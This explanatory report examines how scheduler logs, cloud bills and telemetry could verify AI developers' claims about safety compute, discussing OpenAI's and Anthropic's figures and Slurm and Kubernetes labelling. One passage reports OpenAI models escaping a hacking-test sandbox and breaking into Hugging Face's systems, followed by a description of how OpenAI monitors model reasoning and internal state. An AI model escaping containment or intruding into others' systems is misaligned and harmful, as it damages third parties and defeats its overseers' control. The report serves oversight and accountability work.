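# Cluster scheduler logs and cloud billing tags as audit evidence of AI safety compute

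## What a safety compute claim says and what an auditor needs to test it

AI developers train and run their models on large numbers of specialised chips, whose processing capacity is called "compute". They use it to answer customers' requests, to train and test stronger models, and to do safety work, meaning research intended to make the models less likely to cause harm. A few developers have put a number on the compute they give to safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2023 pledge by OpenAI to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, and a 2026 estimate by Anthropic, based on one week of records, that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety.

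The same companies already keep detailed records of their chips to share machines between teams, pay suppliers and find faults. Whether those records could also prove a safety compute figure to an outsider depends first on what the figure means.

### Four things the claim must fix

An auditor cannot test a claim such as "20% of our compute goes to safety" until the company specifies what it counts as safety work, what total the 20% is taken from, which period the claim covers, and what unit it uses to measure compute. The claim then becomes a fraction, the safety share, which is the compute used for safety work during the stated period divided by the stated total for that period.

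The numerator is the hardest of these to pin down. Gan, an economist who models how a regulator might divide a developer's chips, notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research (work that makes models stronger), and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Filters that screen customers' requests for dangerous content use chips all day and serve safety, but few people would call them research. An auditor cannot settle these cases from the records alone, so the company needs a written rule for what counts as safety compute, fixed before anyone starts counting.

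A developer can accurately report different safety shares for the same month's compute, depending on the denominator. In Gan's reference case, a developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety is 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute (5 divided by 55).

The period matters because total compute can change so fast. Gan's scenario assumes, for illustration, that a developer's stock of compute doubles every six months. He notes that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure did grow that fast, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but he calls the rate a fast case, not an estimate. At that pace, 20 percent of the chips a company holds on the day of its promise is only 5 percent of its stock a year later. If the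 company had instead promised 20 percent of whatever it holds at any time, it would by then owe four times as much compute. A very short period can also mislead, because one week may happen to include a large safety experiment, or none.

A safety compute claim is usually measured in GPU-hours, FLOP or dollars. A GPU-hour is one AI chip held for one hour, whether the chip is busy or not. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a FLOP count can measure either the computation the chips did or the computation they could have done. Dollars measure what the chips cost. If a safety team gets 20 percent of a company's GPU-hours, all on old chips that do a third as much arithmetic per hour as the new chips everyone else uses, its share of the company's FLOP is just under 8 percent.

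### One job, from the researcher to the bill

The chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many calculations at once. A GPU cluster is a large group of servers, each holding several GPUs, connected by a network fast enough for hundreds or thousands of chips to work on one problem. A job is one run of one program on the cluster, along with its request for chips. Many teams want the same chips, so a program called the scheduler queues their jobs, assigns the chips and logs what ran.

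In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher wants to test whether a new model will help a user make a weapon. She submits a short script that names the program to run, requests 64 GPUs for up to twelve hours, and gives the project name "safety-evals". The scheduler queues the job until 64 GPUs are free, starts it, and releases the GPUs when it finishes ten hours later. Its log records the job number, her user name, the project name, the number of GPUs, and the start and end times, from which an accountant can calculate that the job used 640 GPU-hours.

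The person submitting the job supplies the project name, and the scheduler does not check whether the program has anything to do with safety.

Suppose the company rents these machines from a cloud provider. Sixty-four GPUs might come as eight servers of eight chips each. The provider charges for the servers for as long as the company holds them, so its bill for that day shows 1,536 GPU-hours (64 chips for 24 hours). That total includes the researcher's 640 GPU-hours, other teams' jobs and idle time. The company can attach a cost-allocation tag to each server, a name-and-value pair such as "team: research", and the provider will group the charges by tag. But a server keeps the same tag all day even if five teams use it. To find what the safety test cost, the company has to divide the bill using the scheduler's log, which is part of a practice called FinOps.

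A developer that owns its data centre gets no cloud bill, so it must work out an hourly cost from its chip invoices and electricity account.

While the job ran, monitoring software also recorded how busy each chip was, how much power it drew, and how much data crossed the network. Engineers collect these readings, called telemetry, to catch faults and waste, and nobody had to type in a project name to produce them.

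### Five questions to ask of a record

Auditors of company accounts test a number by breaking it into smaller claims, called assertions, and testing those. The American standard on audit evidence is *AS 1105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the audits of listed companies. Under this standard, auditors may use a different set of assertions from the one it lists if theirs is good enough to identify the kinds of error that could occur. That leaves room to apply the method to compute, although a safety share is not part of a financial statement and neither the American nor the international evidence rules were written for one. Four of the five questions below follow the definitions in ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a chapter of the Kenyan accountancy institute's audit manual. The question about category comes from the American standard.

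**Were the GPUs used?** The log records 64 GPUs running "safety-evals" for ten hours. An auditor needs to check that the job used them, because a job that reserved 64 GPUs and left them idle for that time would also add 640 GPU-hours to the safety total. That entry would still be correct under the definition of a GPU-hour.

**Is all use recorded?** Missing records mostly affect the total. If the log shows 10 million GPU-hours of safety work out of 100 million, the share is 10 percent. If a second cluster that never reported to the same scheduler used another 25 million GPU-hours, none of them for safety, the share falls to 8 percent. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes this as one of two ways to cheat any limit on AI development: "to do prohibited things with compute that isn't effectively monitored". The other is to persuade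 auditors of a false split of the compute they can see.

To check the amount claimed, an auditor needs to verify the number of chips and the hours they ran, and the chip type if the claim is in FLOP or dollars. Jobs that crash and restart are an obvious source of double counting.

**Is the compute in the right category?** This is the hardest question to answer about the share of compute spent on safety, because the category depends on a label that somebody chose. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic says it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company that plans that way has little business reason to keep its labels accurate.

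**Is it in the right period?** A ten-hour job on 64 GPUs that starts at 8 p.m. on 31 March uses 256 GPU-hours in the first quarter and 384 in the second. A report that assigns each job to the day it ended counts all 640 in the second. The error is trivial for a job this size, but for a training run of several months it could move a whole quarter's share of the GPU-hours into a later quarter.

The questions do not matter equally for the safety figure and the total. Under the PCAOB standard, the relevance of a test depends partly on whether the auditor designed it to catch overstatement or understatement. A company that wants to report a high safety share gains by overstating safety work and understating the total. The auditor therefore has to trace logged safety jobs back to proof that they ran and were safety work, and also check whether all the chips the company holds appear in the log.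 Checking a sample of safety jobs would not reveal a cluster missing from the log.

### Why outside records count for more

Outside the United States, the usual standard on audit evidence is ISA 500, an international standard that national regulators adopt with their own changes. Britain's version is the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020). Both it and the American standard define audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts the company's account.

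The American text explicitly ranks sources of evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained through someone else. A company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, such as limits on who can edit a file. The same reasoning applies to compute. A developer writes and stores its own scheduler log and employs the administrators who can change it. A cloud provider has its own reason to count rented hours correctly, since it wants to be paid for them.

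A bill can still be weaker evidence than it looks. The provider measures the hours and sets the prices, but the company under audit writes the tags, which are the part of the bill that bears on safety. The provider may not be fully independent either, if it owns a stake in the developer. And bills usually reach an auditor as files that the company has downloaded. Paragraph .10A, added to the American standard in 2024, requires the auditor to learn where the company got such electronic information and how the company kept and processed it. The auditor must then test whether the company modified the information or test the controls over its handling. The PCAOB (2025) applies the paragraph to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor can avoid much of this work by asking the provider to send the bill directly.

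Reports from the company's own systems need testing too. An auditor who asks for "all safety jobs this quarter" receives the output of a query that an employee wrote, not the log itself. The query has a date range, a list of project names and perhaps a filter that drops cancelled jobs. Each of these choices can change the total, and the file will look complete whatever the employee chose. Both standards therefore require the auditor to obtain evidence that such information is accurate and complete, and to judge whether it is detailed enough for the purpose. The auditor could, for example, run the query again or compare its total with a count from another system.

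Several smaller rules in the two standards bear on compute as well:

- Asking the company's staff is not enough by itself. A research director's assurance that the labels are right is a place to begin.
- More evidence of the same kind does not make up for poor quality. If teams choose their labels carelessly, a million log entries are no better than a thousand.
- Consistent evidence from different sources gives more assurance than any one item alone, and where two sources disagree the auditor has to find out why. Reconciliation is the working name for comparing two independently made records and explaining each difference.
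- Electronic records may disappear. The FRC text warns that some cannot be retrieved after a time, so an auditor may have to ask the company to keep them. For telemetry, which piles up quickly, that request would have to come before the period starts.

The IAASB is revising the international standard on audit evidence. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) includes a new definition of audit evidence for digital records, and comments are due by 15 December 2026. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final text.

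### Why the question became practical in 2026

When companies disclosed their safety share of compute only by choice, an error in it did little harm. In 2026 people began proposing rules that would depend on the number. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Project uses "pace" to mean moderating when developers reach a given level of AI capability. Its proposals include minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. The think tank IFP proposed that if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to move compute and staff from the dangerous work to serving customers or making the research safer. By November, Lifland,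 who works at the AI Futures Project, was arguing that nearly every such scheme needs verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which are regular reports of how a company divided its compute, checked by outside auditors.

A law that requires a minimum share of compute for safety gives companies a reason to label capability experiments as safety work, because the label helps them comply.

Auditing AI companies is a new idea. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information. Access alone will not let an auditor verify the share of compute used for safety, because in Gan's judgment developers "do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need". They do keep the records from which such accounts could be made. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) is about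 policing American chip exports, but it proposes that cloud providers use similar records (cluster allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics) to report each customer's compute twice a year. The calculation multiplies a chip's peak speed by its utilization (the fraction of that speed actually used), the seconds it was active and the number of chips. If the researcher's 64 chips could each do 10^15 FLOP per second and ran at 40 percent of that for ten hours, her job used about 9 × 10^20 FLOP.

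That formula has no term for purpose, and an export official doesn't need one to work out how much computing each customer got. A safety share depends on what one customer did with the computing, and the three kinds of record differ most on this point. Scheduler logs include a purpose for each job, in the words of whoever submitted it. Bills give an outside count of the hours, under tags the customer wrote. Telemetry contains only readings of how the chips behaved, with no stated purpose.

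## What developers have claimed and what they showed for it

The best-known safety compute claim is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to find ways to control a "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune magazine, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI said later in 2024 that it was still keeping the promise.

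Both statements can be true at once. The wording does not settle how much computing OpenAI owed, by when, or to whom.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's pledge was for a share of the compute it had secured "to date" in July 2023, so chips it bought later do not raise the amount it must provide. The meaning of "secured" is less clear. It could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also chips it had ordered or reserved for later delivery. An auditor could work out the total under either meaning using OpenAI's inventory from the day of the announcement and the supply contracts it had signed by then.

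OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to date", but many people missed those last two words. In 2024 a group of US senators asked whether the company would honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research, as though it applied to whatever the company held at the time. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20 percent of the 2023 stock would be less than 0.1 percent of what the company held four years later.

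The period is a separate problem, because the amount of computing depends on how long the chips run as well as how many there are. One of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team never learned whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or a small share at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. The table applies these readings to a hypothetical company that had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and runs them around the clock.

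| Reading of the pledge | Chips for safety in year one | GPU-hours in year one | GPU-hours over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the chips in every year | 20,000 | 175 million | 701 million |
| 5% of the chips in every year | 5,000 | 44 million | 175 million |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 9 million | 175 million |

The first reading requires four times as much computing as the other two. Under the last one, a company that gave its safety team 1 percent of its chips in the first year would be exactly on schedule, and nobody could show that it had broken the pledge until July 2027. That row is based on an example from Kahn's source, who imagined a schedule of "1% or 2% for the first three years". The percentages illustrate how loosely OpenAI worded the pledge and don't measure what the team got.

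The announcement was also ambiguous about who would receive the compute. In the opening summary, OpenAI introduced the new team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which most people would take to mean the team's effort. Further down, OpenAI assigned the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which means making a superintelligent system act as people intend. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under that wording, another team's work on controlling superintelligence would count toward the 20%, but work on making the current chatbot refuse harmful requests probably would not.

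OpenAI described the commitment more broadly still in its 2024 reply to the senators. The company said it had promised AI safety no less than a fifth of the compute it had secured, spread over "a multi-year period", where it had earlier said four years. It said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and Sam Altman, the chief executive, made the same point on Twitter.

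Suppose a company's superintelligence team uses 1 percent of the company's compute, other teams use 2 percent on the same problem, and everything else the company calls safety uses 9 percent. Its safety share is then 1, 3 or 12 percent, depending on whether the promise covered only that team, all work on the problem, or everything the company calls safety. The 9 percent would include pre-release tests and filters for dangerous requests, much of which a company selling a chatbot would have to pay for anyway.

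OpenAI said it continued to uphold the commitment but gave no GPU-hour figures. To support this claim, it would have needed to list the projects it counts as safety work and the compute each had used in every quarter since July 2023. The scheduler log could supply the GPU-hours. The list of projects is harder to trust if the company writes it after the dispute has begun, because it can then choose projects that bring the total to 20 percent.

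### The requests that OpenAI refused

About six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leadership set a compute budget for each team and reviewed it every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. The sources said the Superalignment team's budget was far below 20 percent and that executives routinely turned down its flex requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the denials, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

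OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike, who resigned in May 2024, wrote on X, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute." By then OpenAI had dissolved the team of about 25 people.

The sources disagreed only about the timing of the shortage. Five supported Leike's account and said it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and the staff forced his return. One said the trouble had been there from the beginning. Quarterly GPU-hours for one team over less than a year would have resolved this small disagreement.

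All six sources said the team got nothing near 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Their agreement is good evidence for that, but much weaker evidence for any particular figure. Kahn does not report the team's GPU-hours or OpenAI's total, and members of a 25-person team might well not know the total.

A scheduler log would have shown the team's usage but been a poor record of refusals. When an executive turns down a flex request, the researcher has no chips for the experiment, so the job never appears in the log. A team short of chips and a team with few ideas for using them would leave similar entries. The Superalignment team did publish one substantial experiment, in December 2023, in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that lack of compute had held back its more ambitious plans.

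The records that could show whether OpenAI withheld the compute are therefore more ordinary: the quarterly budgets and the flex requests, with the answer to each and who gave it. These probably exist as spreadsheets, messages or tickets. A complete set would show how much compute the team had requested and received by the time it was dissolved. It would not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because on the reading of the schedule most generous to OpenAI, the company could still have been planning to provide most of the compute in the fourth year.

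### Anthropic's estimate for one week in July

Anthropic published a figure for the share of compute it had already used that went to safety work. On 17 September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction), and how it divides its compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do) as examples of that work.

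This is a better claim to audit than the 2023 pledge because it has a numerator, a denominator and dates. The denominator leaves out the compute that serves customers. If research took 55 percent of the company's compute, as in Gan's reference case, 6 percent of research compute would be 3.3 percent of the total. Comparing the 6 percent with OpenAI's 20 percent would mean comparing a share of one week's research compute with a share of the chips OpenAI held three years earlier.

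Over a period as short as a week, other teams' work can also change the safety share. A company might use 100 million GPU-hours for research in a given week, 6 million of them for safety. If it starts a training run the next week that adds 50 million, its safety share drops to 4 percent even though the safety teams did as much as before. The dates run from a Monday to a Monday, so an auditor would need to know whether both Mondays count. The auditor would also need to know the unit, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports percentages without a count of GPU-hours, FLOP or dollars. If a safety team worked mainly on older chips, its share could differ noticeably depending on which unit was used.

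The rule for mixed projects could matter more than any of this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic says compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips, and calls its own figures conservative. An estimate of safety's share is conservative if it doesn't count doubtful cases as safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a detailed design for the disclosures Lifland called for, uses a strict rule of this kind. It counts work that has any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if the work also helps safety.

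Suppose that out of 100 million GPU-hours, 4 million went to projects that only help safety and 6 million to projects that help both safety and capabilities. The safety share is 4 percent under the strict rule, which counts only the first group, 10 percent if all the mixed work counts as safety, and 7 percent if the company counts half of it. A company that voluntarily picks the strict rule makes itself look worse, which is some reason to believe the result. That reason would be weaker if the law required a minimum share. An auditor would want a list of the mixed projects and their hours to calculate the share each way.

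### What the 12 percent refers to

Anthropic also published a figure of about 12 percent, which news outlets interpreted differently. Infobae describes it as safety's share of the research compute that AI agents direct, and Mint and Business Today similarly describe it as the share for "AI-driven AI R&D". On this reading, AI agents at Anthropic devote a larger share of their compute to safety than the research operation as a whole does.

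EconoTimes instead reports that AI-driven work accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute. That figure measures how much compute the agents use, not how much goes to safety. The confusion is understandable because EconoTimes also notes that Anthropic discussed two policies, one that reserves compute for safety work and one that limits the share available to AI research agents. The first would require measuring the share used for safety, and the second would require measuring the share used by agents.

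In a third version, Bloomberg's Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources, depending on the type of research, went toward "safety monitoring". Her percentages fit the first reading, but her numerator, monitoring, is narrower than safety research, and her denominator, "computing resources", sounds like all of the company's compute.

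The first reading is the most likely, since three of the outlets agree on it and Bloomberg's range fits it. If it is right, agents use at most half of all research compute, which an auditor could check. Safety takes 12 percent of the agents' compute and 6 percent of all research compute, so if the agents used more than half, their safety work alone would exceed the whole company's. If they used 20 percent, their safety work would come to 2.4 percent of all research compute. The other 3.6 percent would belong to research that people direct, where safety's share would be 4.5 percent (3.6 divided by 80).

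The disagreement would end if the company reported its GPU-hours for safety and for other research, each split into work that agents direct and work that people direct. To produce these figures, the company has to record who or what started each job. Dean and Larsen's design does this by linking the record of every research job to the agent that launched it.

The best-known number from the same post, that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, does not fill the gap. Mint reports that Anthropic built this measure from internal work records, including Slack messages. It describes work in August, while the compute figures are for July. An agent might also lead hundreds of small coding tasks that together need less compute than one training run directed by humans.

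So far the evidence for both compute figures is Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, and that they will monitor metrics like these. It also wants other AI companies to publish comparable measurements regularly, although Business Today reports that it acknowledges there is no standard method. Without one, Anthropic and a competitor could both report 6 percent while doing quite different amounts of safety work.

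### OpenAI's second 20 percent

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI responded by pausing some training and expanding its monitoring of its own models. In August it put the compute needed for the monitoring at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's old pledge.

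OpenAI's monitoring covers all training and evaluations in which models at the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools, such as running code. It also covers all inference (running a trained model to produce output) with Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not released at the time. One part of the system reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Classifiers also monitor the model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and it stops the run if staff cannot clear the problem in that time. The monitors themselves need computing power to run.

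OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20 percent of a stock of compute, whereas its monitoring figure is the extra compute needed to monitor inference. For every 100 GPU-hours of monitored inference, OpenAI uses roughly another 20 on the monitors, which makes monitoring about 17 percent of the combined 120 hours. Monitoring's share of all OpenAI's compute depends on how much inference the company monitors, which The Next Web notes OpenAI did not disclose. If monitored inference uses 10 percent of the company's compute, the monitors use about 2 percent, and if it uses 40 percent, they use about 8 percent.

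Monitoring compute also rises and falls with the amount of work being monitored. If OpenAI ran twice as many experiments with its most dangerous models, its monitoring compute would roughly double, and a safety share that included monitoring could go up while the company was taking more risk. A fixed promise of compute for research wouldn't grow with the number of experiments. The 2023 announcement was about solving a research problem, and it would be a stretch to count routine surveillance of experiments toward it. The 2024 wording, "safety efforts happening across our company", is broad enough to include that surveillance.

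Dean and Larsen keep the two apart by making monitoring its own type of entry in the company's compute log, with a pointer to the jobs that each monitor watches. An auditor with those pointers could add up the hours on both sides and test the 20 percent directly. Their example of a finished disclosure has invented numbers, but it shows how much the categories matter:

| Use of compute in the example | Share of total |
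|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

A company with this disclosure could say that 4 percent of its compute goes to safety, if it counts all research with minimal effect on capabilities as safety work. It could say 8 percent by adding the classifiers. It could also say about 6 percent by dividing the 4 percent by the 68 percent that goes to both kinds of research. This last calculation is the closest to Anthropic's, and the two give the same answer by coincidence.

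OpenAI gave the public an approximate percentage for the monitoring cost and a description of the system. A spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that the cost reflects internal research and that customers will not pay it. The outside organisations that OpenAI brought in that summer examined other matters. The security company CrowdStrike helped review the Hugging Face breach, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied how the models had behaved.

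### Where OpenAI's compute went in August

In September OpenAI published figures from its own records that come closer to an account of its compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments on 7 August because of early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

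Given these percentages, the other classes must have started with nearly three times as many GPUs as Astra if their increase equalled 85 percent of Astra's loss. The Astra-class share of the GPUs in the analysis therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total number of GPUs shrank by only about 2 percent.

OpenAI takes this as evidence of flexibility, because compute stays valuable and moves to other uses when new controls arrive. The Next Web draws a less comfortable conclusion, that a safety restriction had mostly moved the compute elsewhere, even inside a company that wanted the restriction to work. The figures are also useful to an auditor because they suggest that OpenAI can sort its GPU allocation by class of model, week by week. The same post reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, so the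 company can evidently also break down some of its usage by person.

Neither breakdown shows what share of the compute went to safety. The Astra-class total could include both work to make Astra stronger and tests of whether it was safe, and the restriction may have cut both. The extra GPUs for other models could have gone to safety experiments, capability research or both. An allocation also includes idle chips, and OpenAI's total covers only the workloads it chose to analyse. To calculate a safety share, the company would have to sort the same GPU-hours by purpose, using project names or some other record of what each job was for.

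## Scheduler logs: how jobs are recorded by project

To split GPU-hours by purpose, a company needs a record that ties each job to a project, and the obvious source is the scheduler's log. The two schedulers that matter most here are Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which began as a way to run websites and other online services. In 2023, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops the InternLM language models, had a cluster of 2,288 GPUs on Slurm and another of 2,416 on Kubernetes, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), its study of its own logs.

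### How a job gets its label in Slurm

An administrator creates the main labels before anyone submits a job. *Accounting and Resource Limits*, a chapter of the manual by SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, has administrators add the cluster first, then the accounts, then the users. An account is a name to which Slurm charges jobs, and it usually stands for a team. Accounts can sit inside larger ones, so "alignment" and "interpretability" could both belong to a parent account called "safety". Every user must have a default account, which Slurm charges for a job when the user doesn't name another.

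A researcher running a safety test can name an account in the job script. She can also choose a quality-of-service class (QOS), which affects how soon the job runs and how many chips it may use, and add a workload key, a short project name that Slurm stores separately from the account.

To explain why Slurm has both accounts and workload keys, SchedMD's *Workload Characterization Key (WCKey) Management* gives the example of a climate project that draws on a physics department and a computer science department. The accounts track each department's usage, and the key tracks the project's. At an AI company, a test of whether a model helps people make weapons might similarly involve a biology team and an evaluations team. The workload key is therefore the Slurm label closest to what an auditor of safety compute wants.

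The key is also easy to get wrong. Slurm records keys only if an administrator turns tracking on. Every job then gets one, and if the researcher gives none, Slurm fills in her default key with an asterisk in front, so an auditor can tell which keys people chose. Slurm also accepts new keys by default, so it records a job submitted under "saftey-evals" as a second project without warning, and those hours are missing from the real project's total. A company can prevent this by having Slurm reject any key that an administrator hasn't approved for that user. Slurm's check that users belong to the accounts they name is also optional and off by default.

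Besides the start and end times, Slurm records a final state for each job, such as completed, failed or cancelled.

A Slurm job record may not show how many GPUs the job had. SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* lists the resources Slurm tracks by default, which include processors, memory and energy but not GPUs. A user reported in the support request *sacct cannot print GPU usage information* (Ole, 2021) that Slurm displayed the GPU of a running job but apparently kept no record of it in the database. SchedMD's support staff replied that the site had to add GPUs to the tracked resources. An auditor should ask when the company began tracking GPUs, because records of earlier jobs may have no GPU count.

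### One record and its GPU-hours

Slurm users read the log with the sacct command. The table shows what it could return for a hypothetical safety test, with field names from SchedMD's *sacct*.

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| User | rortiz | The researcher's login |
| Account | alignment | Her default |
| QOS | normal | Her default |
| WCKey | safety-evals | Her script |
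| ReqTRES (resources requested) | gres/gpu=100 | Her script |
| AllocTRES (resources allocated) | gres/gpu=104 | Slurm |
| Start | 2026-04-07T09:00:00 | Slurm |
| End | 2026-04-07T21:30:00 | Slurm |
| State | COMPLETED | Slurm |
| Restarts | 1 | Slurm |

The researcher asked for 100 GPUs on servers that no other job could share. Each server has eight, so Slurm gave her 13 servers, or 104 GPUs. The job in the table therefore used 104 × 12.5 = 1,300 GPU-hours. Multiplying by the 100 GPUs requested would give 1,250, which is too low because nobody else could use the other four. *GPU accounting for AllocTRES is missing GPU subtype for some jobs* (Dockendorf, 2020) includes a real record of the same effect, in which a job asked for one GPU and exclusive use of its server and got two.

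The 1,300 GPU-hours also leave out part of the test's compute. A restart count of 1 means that Slurm had already started this job once and requeued it, perhaps because a server broke. If the first attempt ran for three hours, it used another 312 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 1,612. By default, sacct shows only the latest attempt. The earlier one appears only if whoever runs the query asks for duplicate records.

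Other defaults can also leave jobs out of a report without warning. If no dates are given, sacct lists only jobs since midnight. Ordinary users see only their own jobs, and all users see only jobs on the cluster where they run the command. One option trims each job's start and end times to the requested period, so a job that ran past the end of March is divided correctly between the two quarters.

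A suspended job releases its CPUs to other jobs, but SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling* states that its GPUs stay unavailable to them. The time a job spends suspended counts under the definition of a GPU-hour.

The safety label in this record comes from one word in the researcher's script. Slurm can store the script and its launch command with the job. An auditor who reads the script can see which program ran and on which model and data, which is much better evidence of purpose than the key. But Slurm keeps scripts only if the company turned the setting on beforehand.

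Old records may also have been deleted. Slurm's accounting chapter describes a setting that deletes job records more than twelve months old, with an option to archive them first. A company that used this setting without archiving would not have its 2023 records to show that it had kept a four-year pledge. If the accounting database is down for long enough, the queue of unsaved records fills up and Slurm begins to drop them.

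### What Kubernetes keeps

Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods. A company divides a cluster between teams by creating named sections called namespaces. The ten-hour test on 64 GPUs could run as eight pods of eight GPUs each in the namespace "alignment", with the label "project: safety-evals" on every pod. Each pod's entry shows how many GPUs it requested, when it started and when the programs inside it finished. As in Slurm, the total is 8 pods × 8 GPUs × 10 hours = 640 GPU-hours.

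The main difference is that Kubernetes keeps track of what the cluster is running but has no permanent job history like Slurm's accounting database. Deleting a job also deletes the entries for its pods, and companies can set finished jobs to delete themselves after a fixed time. Kubernetes also writes short event messages, for example when a pod starts, but deletes them after an hour by default.

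A company that wants a quarter's worth of records therefore has to copy them into its own database while they exist. Many use the monitoring program Prometheus, which keeps data for 15 days by default. Prometheus usually gets its information about pods from kube-state-metrics, which leaves out project labels unless an administrator lists the ones to include, so a company could have months of GPU counts by namespace without project names and be unable to add the names later. The Shanghai laboratory could study six months of jobs on its Kubernetes cluster because it had built its own scheduler on top, with a database of jobs.

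### Why teams notice wrong labels

Companies use accounts to ration GPUs, which gives people a reason to run each job under the right account. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* lists the limits an administrator can set, including a cap on the GPUs that an account's jobs can use at the same time. If the safety account has a cap of 1,000 GPUs and a product team runs a 400-GPU job under it by mistake, the safety researchers can use only 600, and somebody will soon ask who is using the other 400.

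Another control sets a total allowance of GPU-minutes. When an account reaches it, Slurm kills the account's running jobs and starts no new ones, which is hard to overlook. Fair-share scheduling instead moves an account down the queue if it has recently used more than its share, so another team's jobs under the safety account would make the safety team wait longer. If the administrator has set no billing weights, though, Slurm measures usage by each job's ordinary processors and ignores its GPUs.

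Kubernetes quotas work similarly but apply to namespaces. An administrator can cap the GPUs a namespace requests, and Kubernetes refuses any new pod that would exceed the cap. A job in the wrong namespace counts against another team's quota. Project labels don't affect that quota, so mislabeling a pod in the right namespace causes no trouble for anyone.

Slurm has the same weakness wherever a label has no effect on the queue. These controls mostly protect account names, which identify teams. They can discourage people from running jobs under another team's account, but nobody loses chips when a safety team runs a capability experiment under its own account.

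### Where the incentive stops

A researcher who moves from a product team to a safety team keeps her old default Slurm account until somebody changes it. Unless she specifies another account, her safety tests run normally under the product account, and the old team may not notice a few small jobs. Slurm adds an asterisk to a workload key when it fills in the default, but it doesn't mark default accounts this way.

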